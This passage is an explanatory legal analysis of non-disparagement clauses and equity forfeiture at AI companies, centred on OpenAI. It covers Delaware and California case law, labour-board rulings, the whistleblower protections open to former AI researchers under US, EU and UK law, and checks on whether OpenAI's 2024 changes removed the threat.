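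PPUs are harder to treat as wages than Schachter's shares were. He could vote his shares and collect dividends from the day he received them, and they had a market price. A PPU depended on profits that OpenAI might never make, and its holder had reported it to the tax authority as worth $0. It also came from a holding company, so OpenAI could say that it had neither paid a wage nor taken one back. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that stock options were not wages under section 221 because they were rights to buy shares, not amounts of money. A company would make the same argument about PPUs. That decision came ten years before *Schachter* and does not bind California's own courts, which might well be more generous to employees. Staff who hold ordinary shares can more easily argue that their equity counts as wages.

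### Delaware's employee choice doctrine

The company has its best chance of winning if the court applies Delaware law, because Delaware's highest court has twice upheld clauses that cost people large sums for joining or becoming competitors.

In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, a financial partnership withheld money from partners who left and competed within four years. A lower court found the condition unreasonable and ordered the firm to pay six of them $12.5 million, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Delaware Supreme Court Validates Forfeiture-for-Competition Provision in Unanimous Reversal of Chancery Court* (2024), the court reasoned that an ordinary noncompete is reviewed for reasonableness because it can deprive someone of her livelihood, while a forfeiture clause is not, because it leaves her free to compete if she is willing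 to give up a benefit. The opinion, as quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes Delaware's regard for freedom of contract as almost "reverential".

Those plaintiffs were partners in a financial firm that had not yet paid them the money. Robert Rutledge managed a plant for LKQ, a car-parts company, on a salary of $109,000. His stock agreements required him to give up his shares, or what he had received for them, if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He did so in 2021, and LKQ demanded the proceeds of eight years of stock awards, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

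Chief Justice Seitz (2024), in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, held that the reasoning in *Cantor Fitzgerald* also applied to Rutledge, even though he had already received and sold his shares. Under the employee choice doctrine, courts hold a person who leaves voluntarily to her decision, since she can compare the value of the new job with the benefit she will lose. Seitz relied on an earlier ruling in which a vice president had to repay more than $200,000 after joining a competitor. The judge in that case called the repayment the return of "a supplemental benefit" and not a penalty. Seitz added that companies would offer staff fewer benefits if courts did not respect the conditions attached to them. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, a federal appeals court then sent the case back to decide only whether Rutledge had broken the agreements.

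These rulings seriously weaken any argument that a company cannot take back vested equity. Under Delaware law, a company can recover even shares that an employee has sold, if the contract gave it that right and she left to compete.

Seitz set out limits to the doctrine in the same opinion. It applies to people who leave voluntarily, so it does little to support OpenAI's former power to cancel the units of anyone it dismissed. The usual defences to a contract claim also remain available, so a former employee in Delaware can still argue that she had no notice of the ban or received nothing for it. Seitz also left open whether courts should review a clawback so extreme in length and hardship that it gives an unsophisticated employee no real choice.

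### From competing to criticising

Delaware courts review noncompetes for reasonableness because they restrain trade, but a promise not to criticise a company does not stop anyone from working. A company could therefore argue that if courts will not review the reasonableness of a forfeiture triggered by competing, they have even less reason to review one triggered by criticism.

The cases resemble OpenAI's situation much less on the question of choice. Rutledge could see from his stock agreements which conduct would make him lose his shares and for how long. OpenAI's staff did not see the ban until they left, so they could not compare the value of speaking with the value of their units when they accepted them. The restrictions in the Delaware cases also lasted from six months to four years, so someone who wanted both the money and the new job could wait for them to expire, which is impossible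 with a lifelong ban.

It is also harder to know what breaches a clause against disparagement than one against competing. People usually know whether they have gone to work for a competitor, but they can reasonably disagree about whether a remark is disparaging, and some agreements let the company decide. A careful person would therefore have to avoid a good deal of speech that the clause might not cover.

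A former employee could also argue under California law that the forfeiture is a penalty. Courts there can refuse to enforce a sum payable for breach if it bears no reasonable relation to the harm the parties could have expected when they made the contract. Losing $2 million for a single post looks like a penalty, especially when a colleague with $200,000 in units would lose a tenth as much for the same words. The Delaware court avoided this problem in *Cantor Fitzgerald* by treating not competing as a condition of being paid, rather than a promise that the partners had broken. OpenAI would find it harder to argue this because its exit agreement contained an express promise not to disparage.

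Critics would add that the public has a stronger interest in hearing about dangerous AI systems than in having one more competitor. Seitz said that forfeitures for competition "do not deprive the public of the employee's services". But a forfeiture that works keeps the employee out of the market, and this did not trouble the court. Under Delaware law, a former employee challenging a forfeiture would need a strong showing that some public policy outweighs freedom of contract. Whistleblower statutes are the most obvious source of such a policy, for the reports they cover.

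California rejects Delaware's approach to competition. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965), its Supreme Court refused to let a company stop a retired employee's pension because he had joined a competitor. The decision rested on a statute that protects the right to work in a lawful trade but does not protect criticism. A researcher in California therefore has clearer protection if she joins a competitor than if she criticizes her former employer. To keep her equity after criticizing the company, she would have to rely on arguments about consideration, notice and the wage laws.

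A Delaware court would probably enforce a clause that appeared in plain words in the original grant, lasted a year or two and applied to people who resigned. OpenAI's clause applied to people who resigned, but it was not stated plainly in the original grant and was not limited to a year or two.

### Later Delaware cases

Two later cases are closer to an AI company's equity plan, though neither concerned criticism. *Payscale v. Norman* (2025) involved profit interest units, which resemble PPUs more than ordinary shares do. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Courts Limit Noncompete Enforcement in Incentive Plans*, the company could cancel the units without payment if the holder broke his promises. After he joined two competitors, the company asked the court to enforce his noncompete. The Court of Chancery declined to find that he had received nothing for his promise, but it refused to enforce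 the noncompete because it was too broad. Delaware judges are thus still willing to refuse direct enforcement of a promise, even though they accept a forfeiture for the same conduct.

The other case was closer to speech, because William Blodgett, a co-founder of the housing company Fairstead, had breached confidentiality. The company cancelled his whole stake after dismissing him. In May 2026 Laster ruled that the company had gone too far, according to HRD's *Court limits employer's right to cancel fired exec's equity for cause*, and Blodgett kept most of his equity. By then the dispute had lasted four years, and the court still had to decide the remedy. The ruling is encouraging for former employees, but few of them could wait that long.

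### The National Labor Relations Board's ruling

Federal labour law offers a separate argument against the ban on criticism. *McLaren Macomb* (2023) concerned severance agreements that a Michigan hospital had offered to 11 workers it was laying off. The agreements barred them from disparaging the hospital or disclosing the terms. The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that protects the right of staff to act together over working conditions, held that the hospital broke the law simply by offering such broad terms, because it was asking staff to give up rights that Congress had granted them.

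The decision doesn't cover many senior people at AI companies, because the law excludes supervisors, such as a team leader who can hire or discipline staff, and managers who shape company policy. The law also protects speech only if it has some connection to working conditions. A complaint that staff are too overworked to test a model properly might qualify, but a warning that the model could help someone build a weapon might not. The Board normally has to receive a complaint within six months.

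The decision has also lost official support. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 without adopting all of the Board's reasoning. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance that applied the decision broadly. The Board had too few members to decide cases for most of that year, until it regained a quorum in December with a Republican majority. By custom, it overturns precedents only with three votes. *McLaren Macomb* was still a precedent at the start of 2026 but was vulnerable to being overruled, so a lawyer would check its status before relying on it.

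### A researcher who returns a different release

Nadia, a hypothetical researcher, lives in Oakland. She worked in her company's San Francisco office for four years and supervised nobody. She holds vested profit units worth $2 million in a Delaware holding company, and some unvested units. Her grant agreement specifies Delaware law and requires her to sign "a general release in a form acceptable to the Company" within 60 days of leaving.

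When she resigns, the company offers no severance and sends her a release that includes a lifelong ban on criticism. She instead returns a release that only gives up her legal claims. Three months later she publishes an article, based entirely on public documents, that calls the company's safety testing inadequate. The company cancels all her units.

| Question | Likely answer | How settled |
|---|---|---|
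| Can she set aside Delaware law for promises tied to her job? | Yes, under section 925 | Largely settled |
| Does Californian law also govern the cancellation of her units? | Perhaps, because they were pay | Unsettled |
| Has she lost her unvested units? | Yes | Settled by *Schachter* |
| Did she promise not to criticise the company? | No, because she never signed the ban | Settled, unless her earlier papers contain one |
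| Did her plain release meet the 60-day condition? | She has a good argument that it did | Unsettled |
| Are her vested profit units wages? | Possibly, though shares would be an easier case | Unsettled |
| Could the company cancel them under Delaware law if she had joined a competitor? | Yes, if her grant agreement clearly provided for it | Largely settled |
| Could it cancel them under Delaware law for criticism? | Only if her papers allow it, and perhaps not then | Unsettled |
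| Does *McLaren Macomb* help her? | Only if her article concerns working conditions | Unsettled |

Nadia has a good case, mostly because of the plain release. If a court accepts that the release met the condition, the company has no grounds to cancel her units, and she may not need to prove that they are wages.

Small changes in the facts would greatly change her prospects. If she had signed the company's version, she would have to overturn her own agreement by proving duress, unconscionability or a lack of consideration. If the company had paid her $50,000 to sign, she could no longer argue a lack of consideration, and duress would be harder to prove. If she had worked in New York, she would lose the protection of both section 925 and California's wage laws.

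Her case would be weakest if the grant agreement had stated plainly, four years earlier, that her units would lapse if she criticised the company within two years of leaving. She would then have had notice, and the units themselves would have been consideration. She would have to rely mainly on the wage laws, and it is unclear whether those cover her profit units. OpenAI's clause was open to attack largely because the company had not mentioned the ban on criticism in the papers it gave staff at the start. A company that disclosed the ban at that stage could write a clause that is fairer in its procedure and much harder to defeat.

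### Why the question remains open

No court appears to have decided whether an AI company may cancel a former employee's vested equity for refusing to sign a ban on criticism or for breaking one. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's units, and it released most former staff from the ban within days of the first news reports, so nobody had lost equity to sue over. Even if someone had lost units, the arbitration clause in the exit agreement would have sent most disputes to a private hearing, whose result would not bind any court. Section 925 would not necessarily have prevented this, since an employee can use it to keep an arbitration in California but not to avoid arbitration.

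A company can keep the law uncertain for a long time. If a former employee sues over cancelled units and looks likely to win, the company can restore the units in a confidential settlement, and the next person to leave will receive the same papers with no ruling to rely on. The evidence on noncompetes suggests that many people obey terms no court would enforce, so a company can benefit from a doubtful clause as long as it avoids a judgment.

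## Speaking out lawfully while bound by an agreement

Some laws allow a former employee to make certain reports even if a court would otherwise enforce her promise of silence. These reports are called protected disclosures, and the law shields the people who make them from retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on its subject, its recipient and what the person making it believes. A researcher could safely tell a regulator about a false statement to investors, but could break her contract by giving the same facts to a newspaper.

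A law may protect a former employee who speaks out by voiding her promise of silence, forbidding the company to retaliate, or preventing it from suing over trade secrets. None of these protections necessarily saves her vested equity, because a court may treat the clause that cancels her units separately from the promise of silence.

### What to report

Reports of lawbreaking have the broadest protection. Suppose an AI company tells investors that outside experts tested its new model for dangerous abilities, when it had cancelled the tests. A former researcher who knows this can report a possible securities fraud, even if her real worry is safety. US law forbids fraud in the sale of securities by private companies as well as listed ones.

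California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers reports of suspected violations of federal, state or local law. An employer may not adopt or enforce a policy that prevents such reports, or retaliate against an employee who makes one. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake. But section 1102.5 does not protect her if the conduct she describes is dangerous but legal.

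California partly filled that gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models. It protects reports that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that gives many users bad medical advice would not qualify, however many people it harmed.

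SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. Releasing a model in breach of that framework is now illegal for them. Bommasani and colleagues had described this kind of conduct as risky but legal.

The law protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and happens to discover such a risk may not qualify. The law does not protect contractors or researchers at outside organisations that test models before release. Gitau and colleagues consider these outside researchers among the people best placed to notice when a company reports its results selectively.

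SB 53 forbids a developer to "enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, but it does not mention former employees. A safety researcher who signs such an exit agreement before her last day can argue that the company broke the law by making it. If she signs a week after leaving, the company can reply that she was no longer an employee. No court appears to have decided the point.

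| Law | What the report must concern | Former staff | Effect on a promise of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | A possible breach of US securities law | Covered | The company may not use it to impede a report to the regulator |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | Unclear if the company retaliates after they leave | The company may not enforce a policy that prevents the report |
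| SB 53 | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Not mentioned | The developer may not make a contract that prevents the report |
| EU whistleblower directive | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws | Covered | No agreement can waive the reporter's rights |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | A crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, and a few other subjects | Covered | The promise is void as far as it prevents a protected disclosure |

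From 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. Much conduct that is unwise but lawful in the United States may therefore breach EU law. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without breaking them.

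British law comes closest to protecting warnings of danger. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can report that someone's health or safety is or is likely to be in danger, even if no one has broken the law. The worker must reasonably believe the report is in the public interest.

### A lawsuit about warnings of future harm

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is trying to get safety warnings covered by California's protection for reports of lawbreaking. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in a state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon became one of its leaders. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, rejected his calls for safety measures on the Grok chatbot and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present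 on AI safety to company leaders. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

In the complaint, Kim alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts, from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. Kim thus frames a warning about danger as a warning about future lawbreaking. If a court accepts this framing, many safety concerns could qualify for protection under older laws. xAI could answer that Kim was predicting what might go wrong and had no actual violation to report.

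Kim cannot easily rely on SB 53, because he lost his job about three months before it took effect. His case also concerns warnings he gave inside the company while he worked there, so it is unlikely to decide what former employees may tell outsiders or whether they keep their equity.

### To whom: the Securities and Exchange Commission

Of the US bodies that receive reports of wrongdoing, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has the clearest rule against silencing contracts. Its Rule 21F-17, in force since August 2011, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with its staff about a possible securities violation. The rule also forbids enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a report.

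According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), a company can break the rule even if the employee still reports. An agreement that permits reporting in one clause can still break the rule through a restriction in another. The SEC charged the games company Activision Blizzard with a violation for requiring departing staff to tell the company if an agency contacted them, even though it let them report to agencies.

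The SEC also pays awards to people whose information leads to large penalties, and it treats a contract that removes this incentive as an obstacle to reporting. Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, let departing staff take part in government investigations but made some of them give up any award, and it paid a $225,000 penalty in 2023. An SEC regional director warned both private and public companies against agreements that "in any way disincentivize" staff from coming forward (SEC, 2023).

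In May 2026 the shoe retailer Foot Locker paid $148,000 over a similar waiver, which about 148 departing employees had signed in return for severance. The SEC found a violation even though it knew of no case in which the company had enforced the waiver or an employee had stayed silent because of it (*In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc*, 2026). Foot Locker had begun removing the clause before the SEC contacted it, but had missed some templates.

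The case most like OpenAI's concerned D. E. Shaw, a New York hedge fund firm. From 2011 to 2023, the firm made about 400 departing employees sign a release before they could receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. If they did not sign, some of those who left voluntarily also had to return deferred pay they had already received and cover the firm's legal costs of recovering it. Employees who signed confirmed that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency.

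Anyone who had already gone to the SEC therefore had to lie or lose the money. The SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co., L.P.* (2023) records that the firm's confidentiality terms and release at first discouraged one former employee from speaking to the regulator. In 2017 the firm emailed all its staff that nothing in their agreements stopped them from reporting. The SEC still found a violation because the firm kept the old wording in its release for another six years. D. E. Shaw paid $10 million without admitting or denying the findings.

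The order does not forbid companies from making deferred pay conditional on signing a release. The SEC objected to what the release contained and to the secrecy terms in the employment contracts. A company that lets former staff speak freely to the SEC could therefore comply with Rule 21F-17 while still forbidding them to criticise it in public and threatening to cancel their vested equity.

The rule's small penalties limit how much it deters. D. E. Shaw paid about $25,000 for each person who signed a release, and Foot Locker paid $1,000. NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC’s Enforcement* calculates that the security company Brink's paid $40 for each of at least 10,000 affected employees. Brink's total of $400,000 was the largest penalty for violating this rule alone until D. E. Shaw's. A $10 million penalty would be a minor expense for an AI company worth hundreds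 of billions.

Only the SEC can enforce Rule 21F-17, so a former employee cannot sue under it. According to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), the Foot Locker case was the first since Paul Atkins became the SEC's chair in 2025, and every company in the SEC's cases under the rule has settled. No court has therefore ruled on the SEC's broad reading of the rule, and an AI company with a large legal budget might challenge it.

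### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

In June 2024, a month after Vox published OpenAI's exit papers, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They then wrote to Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair at the time, on 1 July. They alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to waive whistleblower awards. If so, the agreements had much the same faults as those in the SEC's earlier cases.

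Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, said the SEC had responded to the complaint. The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*).

The whistleblowers also gave the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long worked on whistleblower law. His staff asked OpenAI for records twice in July. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman and requested a reply within two weeks. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and for copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to speak to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced.

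OpenAI replied publicly that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). A spokesperson added that the company had voided its non-disparagement terms in May and updated its documents. Altman wrote on X that it had also voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. Grassley's office had not yet received the documents it had requested.

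These replies addressed criticism and equity more fully than the complaint's own subjects, which were confidentiality, consent and awards. D. E. Shaw also had a policy that allowed reports, but the SEC did not accept that it cured a contract with different terms. OpenAI's updated agreements may have solved the problem, but confirming that would require reading their wording.

The SEC does not appear to have brought a case against OpenAI. Its list of actions under the rule up to January 2025 does not include the company, and the next action, 16 months later, was against Foot Locker. The SEC can close an inquiry without publishing its reasons, so the lack of a case does not show that OpenAI complied with the rule. Neither Grassley nor OpenAI seems to have published full answers to his questions. In 2025 Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but Congress has not passed it.

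### Other people who can receive a report

A former employee with evidence of a crime could report it to the Justice Department. The department's fraud division announced a whistleblower programme in October 2026, according to *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026). Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* describes cash rewards for tips about criminal fraud. Under federal law, retaliating against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Gitau and colleagues point out that this law would not cover the same report if it were made to Congress.

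SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, to a federal authority, and to certain people inside the company. A former employee no longer has a manager to tell, so in practice she would report to the attorney general or a federal authority.

The EU's whistleblower directive lets a whistleblower report to an outside authority without telling the company first. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has run an online tool for anonymous reports since November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco can also report to the office, but she may find it hard to use European law to protect herself from an American employer.

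British law protects reports to the employer, to a legal adviser, and to "prescribed persons", a list of regulators that includes the Information Commissioner and the Financial Conduct Authority. Each regulator has its own remit, and a worker who warns the wrong one about a dangerous model could lose the protection unless she reasonably believed the subject fell within its remit.

### With what evidence

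A researcher can report before she can prove her case, since these laws generally require only a reasonable belief. She can describe a failed safety test from memory, with its date and the names of those who saw the result, and leave the SEC to demand the records. This is also safer than copying files, which the law protects less clearly than what she tells a regulator.

If her report has to include a trade secret, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal. A company must mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements with staff. If it doesn't, it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from her when it sues her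 under the act.

The immunity has several limits:

- It applies to trade-secret claims, and the act does not mention claims for breach of contract. A court might refuse to let a company punish the same report under a different name, but the employee cannot count on it.
- It does not excuse unlawful access to files. If she uses a colleague's password to copy test results after she resigns, the company can still pursue her for that.
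- It requires a suspected violation of law. SB 53 lets a safety researcher report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but federal immunity may not cover any trade secrets in her report.

The last limit is a particular problem for AI staff because the details that make a warning convincing are often secret. A regulator would learn little from "the model is dangerous", but the results and methods of an unpublished test might be trade secrets. A researcher can reduce the risk by leaving out technical details the regulator doesn't need. She may also have grounds to suspect a violation, for example if the company has departed from its published framework.

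Section 1102.5 does not apply to actions an employer takes against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, so a company may try to present its response to a whistleblower as protecting its trade secrets.

The EU directive goes further. A person who reasonably believes that a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a duty of secrecy. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime.

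### Whether to go public

United States law gives little protection to disclosures made to journalists. Rule 21F-17 covers communication with the SEC, while section 1102.5 and SB 53 cover disclosures to listed officials and people inside the company. The First Amendment restricts the government, so it does not stop a private company from enforcing a contract against a former employee who speaks to a newspaper.

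A person who goes to the press first may also lose legal benefits. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, someone who suffers retaliation for reporting to the SEC can sue for reinstatement and double back pay, but only if she reported in writing before the retaliation. If the company punishes her for a newspaper interview before she writes to the SEC, she can't sue under the Act for that punishment. She may also lose a whistleblower award. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about possible foreign bribery but gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way. A federal appeals court upheld the SEC's decision to pay him nothing.

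Under an important exception in California's Government Code, an employer may not put a term in a separation agreement that stops someone from disclosing "information about unlawful acts in the workplace". Such acts include harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. The law does not limit whom she may tell, so it might protect an article that accuses a company of punishing staff illegally. It is less clear whether lying to investors about a model, or breaking SB 53, is an unlawful act "in the workplace". The law does not protect criticism of lawful conduct.

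Under the EU directive, a reporter can normally go public if she has told an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes that the public faces imminent or obvious danger, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach. Those exceptions could matter a great deal if her concern is about a model due for release next week.

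Britain sets extra conditions for a worker who goes to the press. She must reasonably believe that her allegation is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. She must usually have raised the matter with her employer or a regulator already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The rules are looser for an "exceptionally serious" failure, a term the act does not define.

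If the disclosure meets these conditions, section 43J voids any part of an agreement between worker and employer that would prevent the disclosure. The rest of a non-disparagement clause survives. Because the section covers agreements with the employer, a company could argue that it does not apply to an equity agreement with an American parent or holding company.

After two researchers resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its military work, colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts, found a lifelong ban on criticism and raised the issue. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), Google said that new employees would no longer face restrictions after leaving, but it did not change existing contracts. Section 43J already prevents Google from using the ban against a protected disclosure, but it probably would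 not protect a researcher who publicly says only that an AI company should not work for the military.

### Three statements by the same researcher

Suppose a safety researcher has left an AI company with $2 million in vested units. Her exit agreement includes a lifelong ban on criticism, and she considers making one of three statements:

1. She writes to a financial regulator that the company told investors about outside safety tests that never took place.
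2. She warns an authority that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that managers consider its weak safeguards good enough. The company has followed its published framework and broken no American law.
3. She writes a newspaper article, based on public documents, that calls the company's safety policy too weak to rely on.

The table shows whether each place's law would override the ban, assuming that she had worked there.

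| Statement | US federal law | California | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, to a regulator | Yes | Probably, though her status as a former employee adds doubt | Yes, if the fraud breaks an EU law on the directive's list | Yes |
| Lawful danger, to an authority | Generally no | Possibly, under SB 53 | Possibly, if it breaks the AI Act or defeats its purpose | Yes, if the authority is the right one |
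| Critical article | No | No | No | Probably not |

The fraud report has the best protection, and the company could not lawfully use the ban to stop it. Her equity is less secure. If the company cancelled her units because she reported, the SEC could bring a case under Rule 21F-17, but any penalty would normally go to the US Treasury, not to her. She could sue under Dodd-Frank if she had reported to the SEC in writing before the company cancelled the units. The company might argue that the act protects the terms and conditions of employment and that her employment had already ended. Double back pay, one of the act's remedies, is also a poor fit for someone who has lost units but no salary.

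If the company were listed, she could also rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. The Labor Department's regulations under the Act define "employee" to include people who have left. SpaceX and Anthropic came under these rules when they listed in 2026.

While she was employed, SB 53 would clearly have protected her for warning about the biological weapon, because she worked in safety and the statute lists that kind of danger. Now that she has left, she would have to persuade a court that the protection continued, or that the company had broken the law by asking her to sign the ban. SB 53 would not cover a warning that the same model threatened to put thousands of people out of work.

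In a letter published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 22 organisations that supported his bill said technology workers' past disclosures were often about conduct "dangerous but not yet illegal". A researcher who wants to warn about such conduct may do better to check what the company has told others about the danger. Releasing a dangerous model may be lawful, but misleading investors about its safeguards could be securities fraud, and SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If she reasonably suspects either, she can report that violation as well as the danger.

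The newspaper article reveals no secrets but has the least protection. Whistleblower laws protect people who disclose information about wrongdoing or danger, and her article only gives an opinion about a public document. British law might help if the article included specific facts about a danger to health or safety and met the conditions for going to the press. Otherwise, she can publish safely only if she never agreed to the ban or the company has released her from it. If neither is true, she would need to be prepared to argue in court that the ban was never binding.

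## Checking whether a company has removed the threat

Whistleblower law does little to protect a former employee who wants to criticise her company's lawful conduct, so it matters a great deal whether the company has given up its power to punish her. Companies usually announce such a change in a message to staff or a statement to the press. A company can be sincere and still keep part of that power, because the relevant clauses are spread across several documents and it may have changed only one.

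### Six checks

An employee or journalist can test an announcement by asking six questions:

1. Has the company deleted the clause for people who leave from now on? The best evidence is the current exit agreement. A new hiring contract is not enough, because the next people to leave signed the old one.
2. Has it released past signatories in writing?
3. Has it amended the equity plan, the grant agreements and any holding company's operating agreement? If not, it may still be able to cancel units or buy them back.
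4. Do former employees have a right to take part in share sales, whatever they have said about the company?
5. May people disclose the terms they signed? If they can't, outsiders have to take the company's word on the other points.
6. Could the company restore the power without the former employee's consent? It could not if the plan stated that no amendment may reduce a former holder's rights unless she agrees in writing.

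A release protects a former employee better than a promise not to enforce, because it ends her duty to stay silent, while the promise leaves that duty in the contract. Suppose a company makes such a promise in 2024, and new owners sue her in 2030 over an article she has just published. A court might well hold them to the promise because she relied on it, but she would have to pay a lawyer to argue the point. With a signed release, she could expect to end the case much sooner.

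A check is met if the company has clearly said it made the change and nothing known contradicts it. It is unmet if the known terms fall short, and unknown if the answer depends on documents that are not public.

### How far OpenAI's changes go

OpenAI meets the first check and most of the second. The others are unmet or can't be settled from public documents.

| Check | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
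| Clause deleted for new leavers | Met | OpenAI said it was removing the clause from its standard exit papers |
| Past signatories released in writing | Met for most, unmet for mutual agreements | OpenAI kept mutual non-disparagement agreements in force |
| Plan documents amended | Unknown | The papers that govern staff equity since the 2025 restructuring are not public |
| Access to sales guaranteed | Unmet | Former staff can sell under a company policy, with no known right to do so |
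| Terms may be disclosed | Unknown | The reported release does not mention the confidentiality clause |
| Company cannot restore the power alone | Unknown for cancellation, unmet for sales | OpenAI can change its own sales policy |

In May 2024, after Vox exposed its threats to vested equity, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its "standard departure paperwork". The word "standard" leaves room for different terms in individually negotiated agreements. According to NDTV, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, made a broader pledge to US senators in July that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the agreements were mutual.

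In a memo reported by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms they had signed. Non-solicitation terms typically restrict people from recruiting former colleagues or approaching clients. A handful of people confirmed publicly that they had received the memo. In its statement to the press, OpenAI said it would "release" former employees from their non-disparagement obligations. This wording is stronger than the memo's, and a former employee whom OpenAI sued would naturally rely on it.

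The exception for mutual agreements has a reasonable basis, since a former employee may want to keep the company's promise not to disparage her. But OpenAI could have let each person choose, or released them from their side of the agreement while staying bound by its own. It does not appear to have said how many people the exception covers. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority of past employees", which could leave out anywhere from a few people to nearly half. Those with mutual agreements probably had a lawyer or enough seniority to bargain, so they may include some of the people who know most about how the company makes decisions.

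### The plan documents and the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI told the senators that it had updated its documents to reflect its promise not to cancel vested equity. It had also withdrawn the provision that let it buy back a former employee's units whenever it chose. But OpenAI has not published the amended documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also gave up its power to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero.

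OpenAI's restructuring then made its old equity documents a poor guide to the new ones. In May 2025 Sam Altman announced a move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", as quoted in Thurrott's *Open AI Steps Back from the For-Profit Cliff*. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, and stock replaced PPUs.

Switching from units to stock does not by itself remove the threat, because a company can write a cancellation clause or a repurchase right into a stock agreement as easily as into a unit agreement. No public document appears to show whether the new agreements kept the requirement to sign a release within 60 days or the company's power over dismissed employees' holdings.

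In its May 2024 memo, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel "any Vested Units", which at the time meant PPUs. Someone whose units have since become shares would want to know whether that promise still applies. In its press statement, OpenAI said that it "never will take away vested equity", which covers shares as well. The simplest solution would be for her to ask the company to confirm in writing that it will not cancel her shares or force her to sell them because of anything she says.

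### Access to share sales

The risk of exclusion from share sales has fallen a good deal since May 2024. In June 2024, OpenAI told employees that current and former staff could "participate equally in its annual tender offers", according to Fortune. Fortune added that the looser rules might allow Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, former OpenAI employees who led its rival Anthropic, to sell any OpenAI shares they owned.

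OpenAI seems to have kept to the policy. Fortune (2025) reported that current and former employees planned to sell in the next round at a $500 billion valuation, and the buyback reported in August 2026 also included former staff. None of these reports shows how OpenAI treated a prominent critic, which would be the best test.

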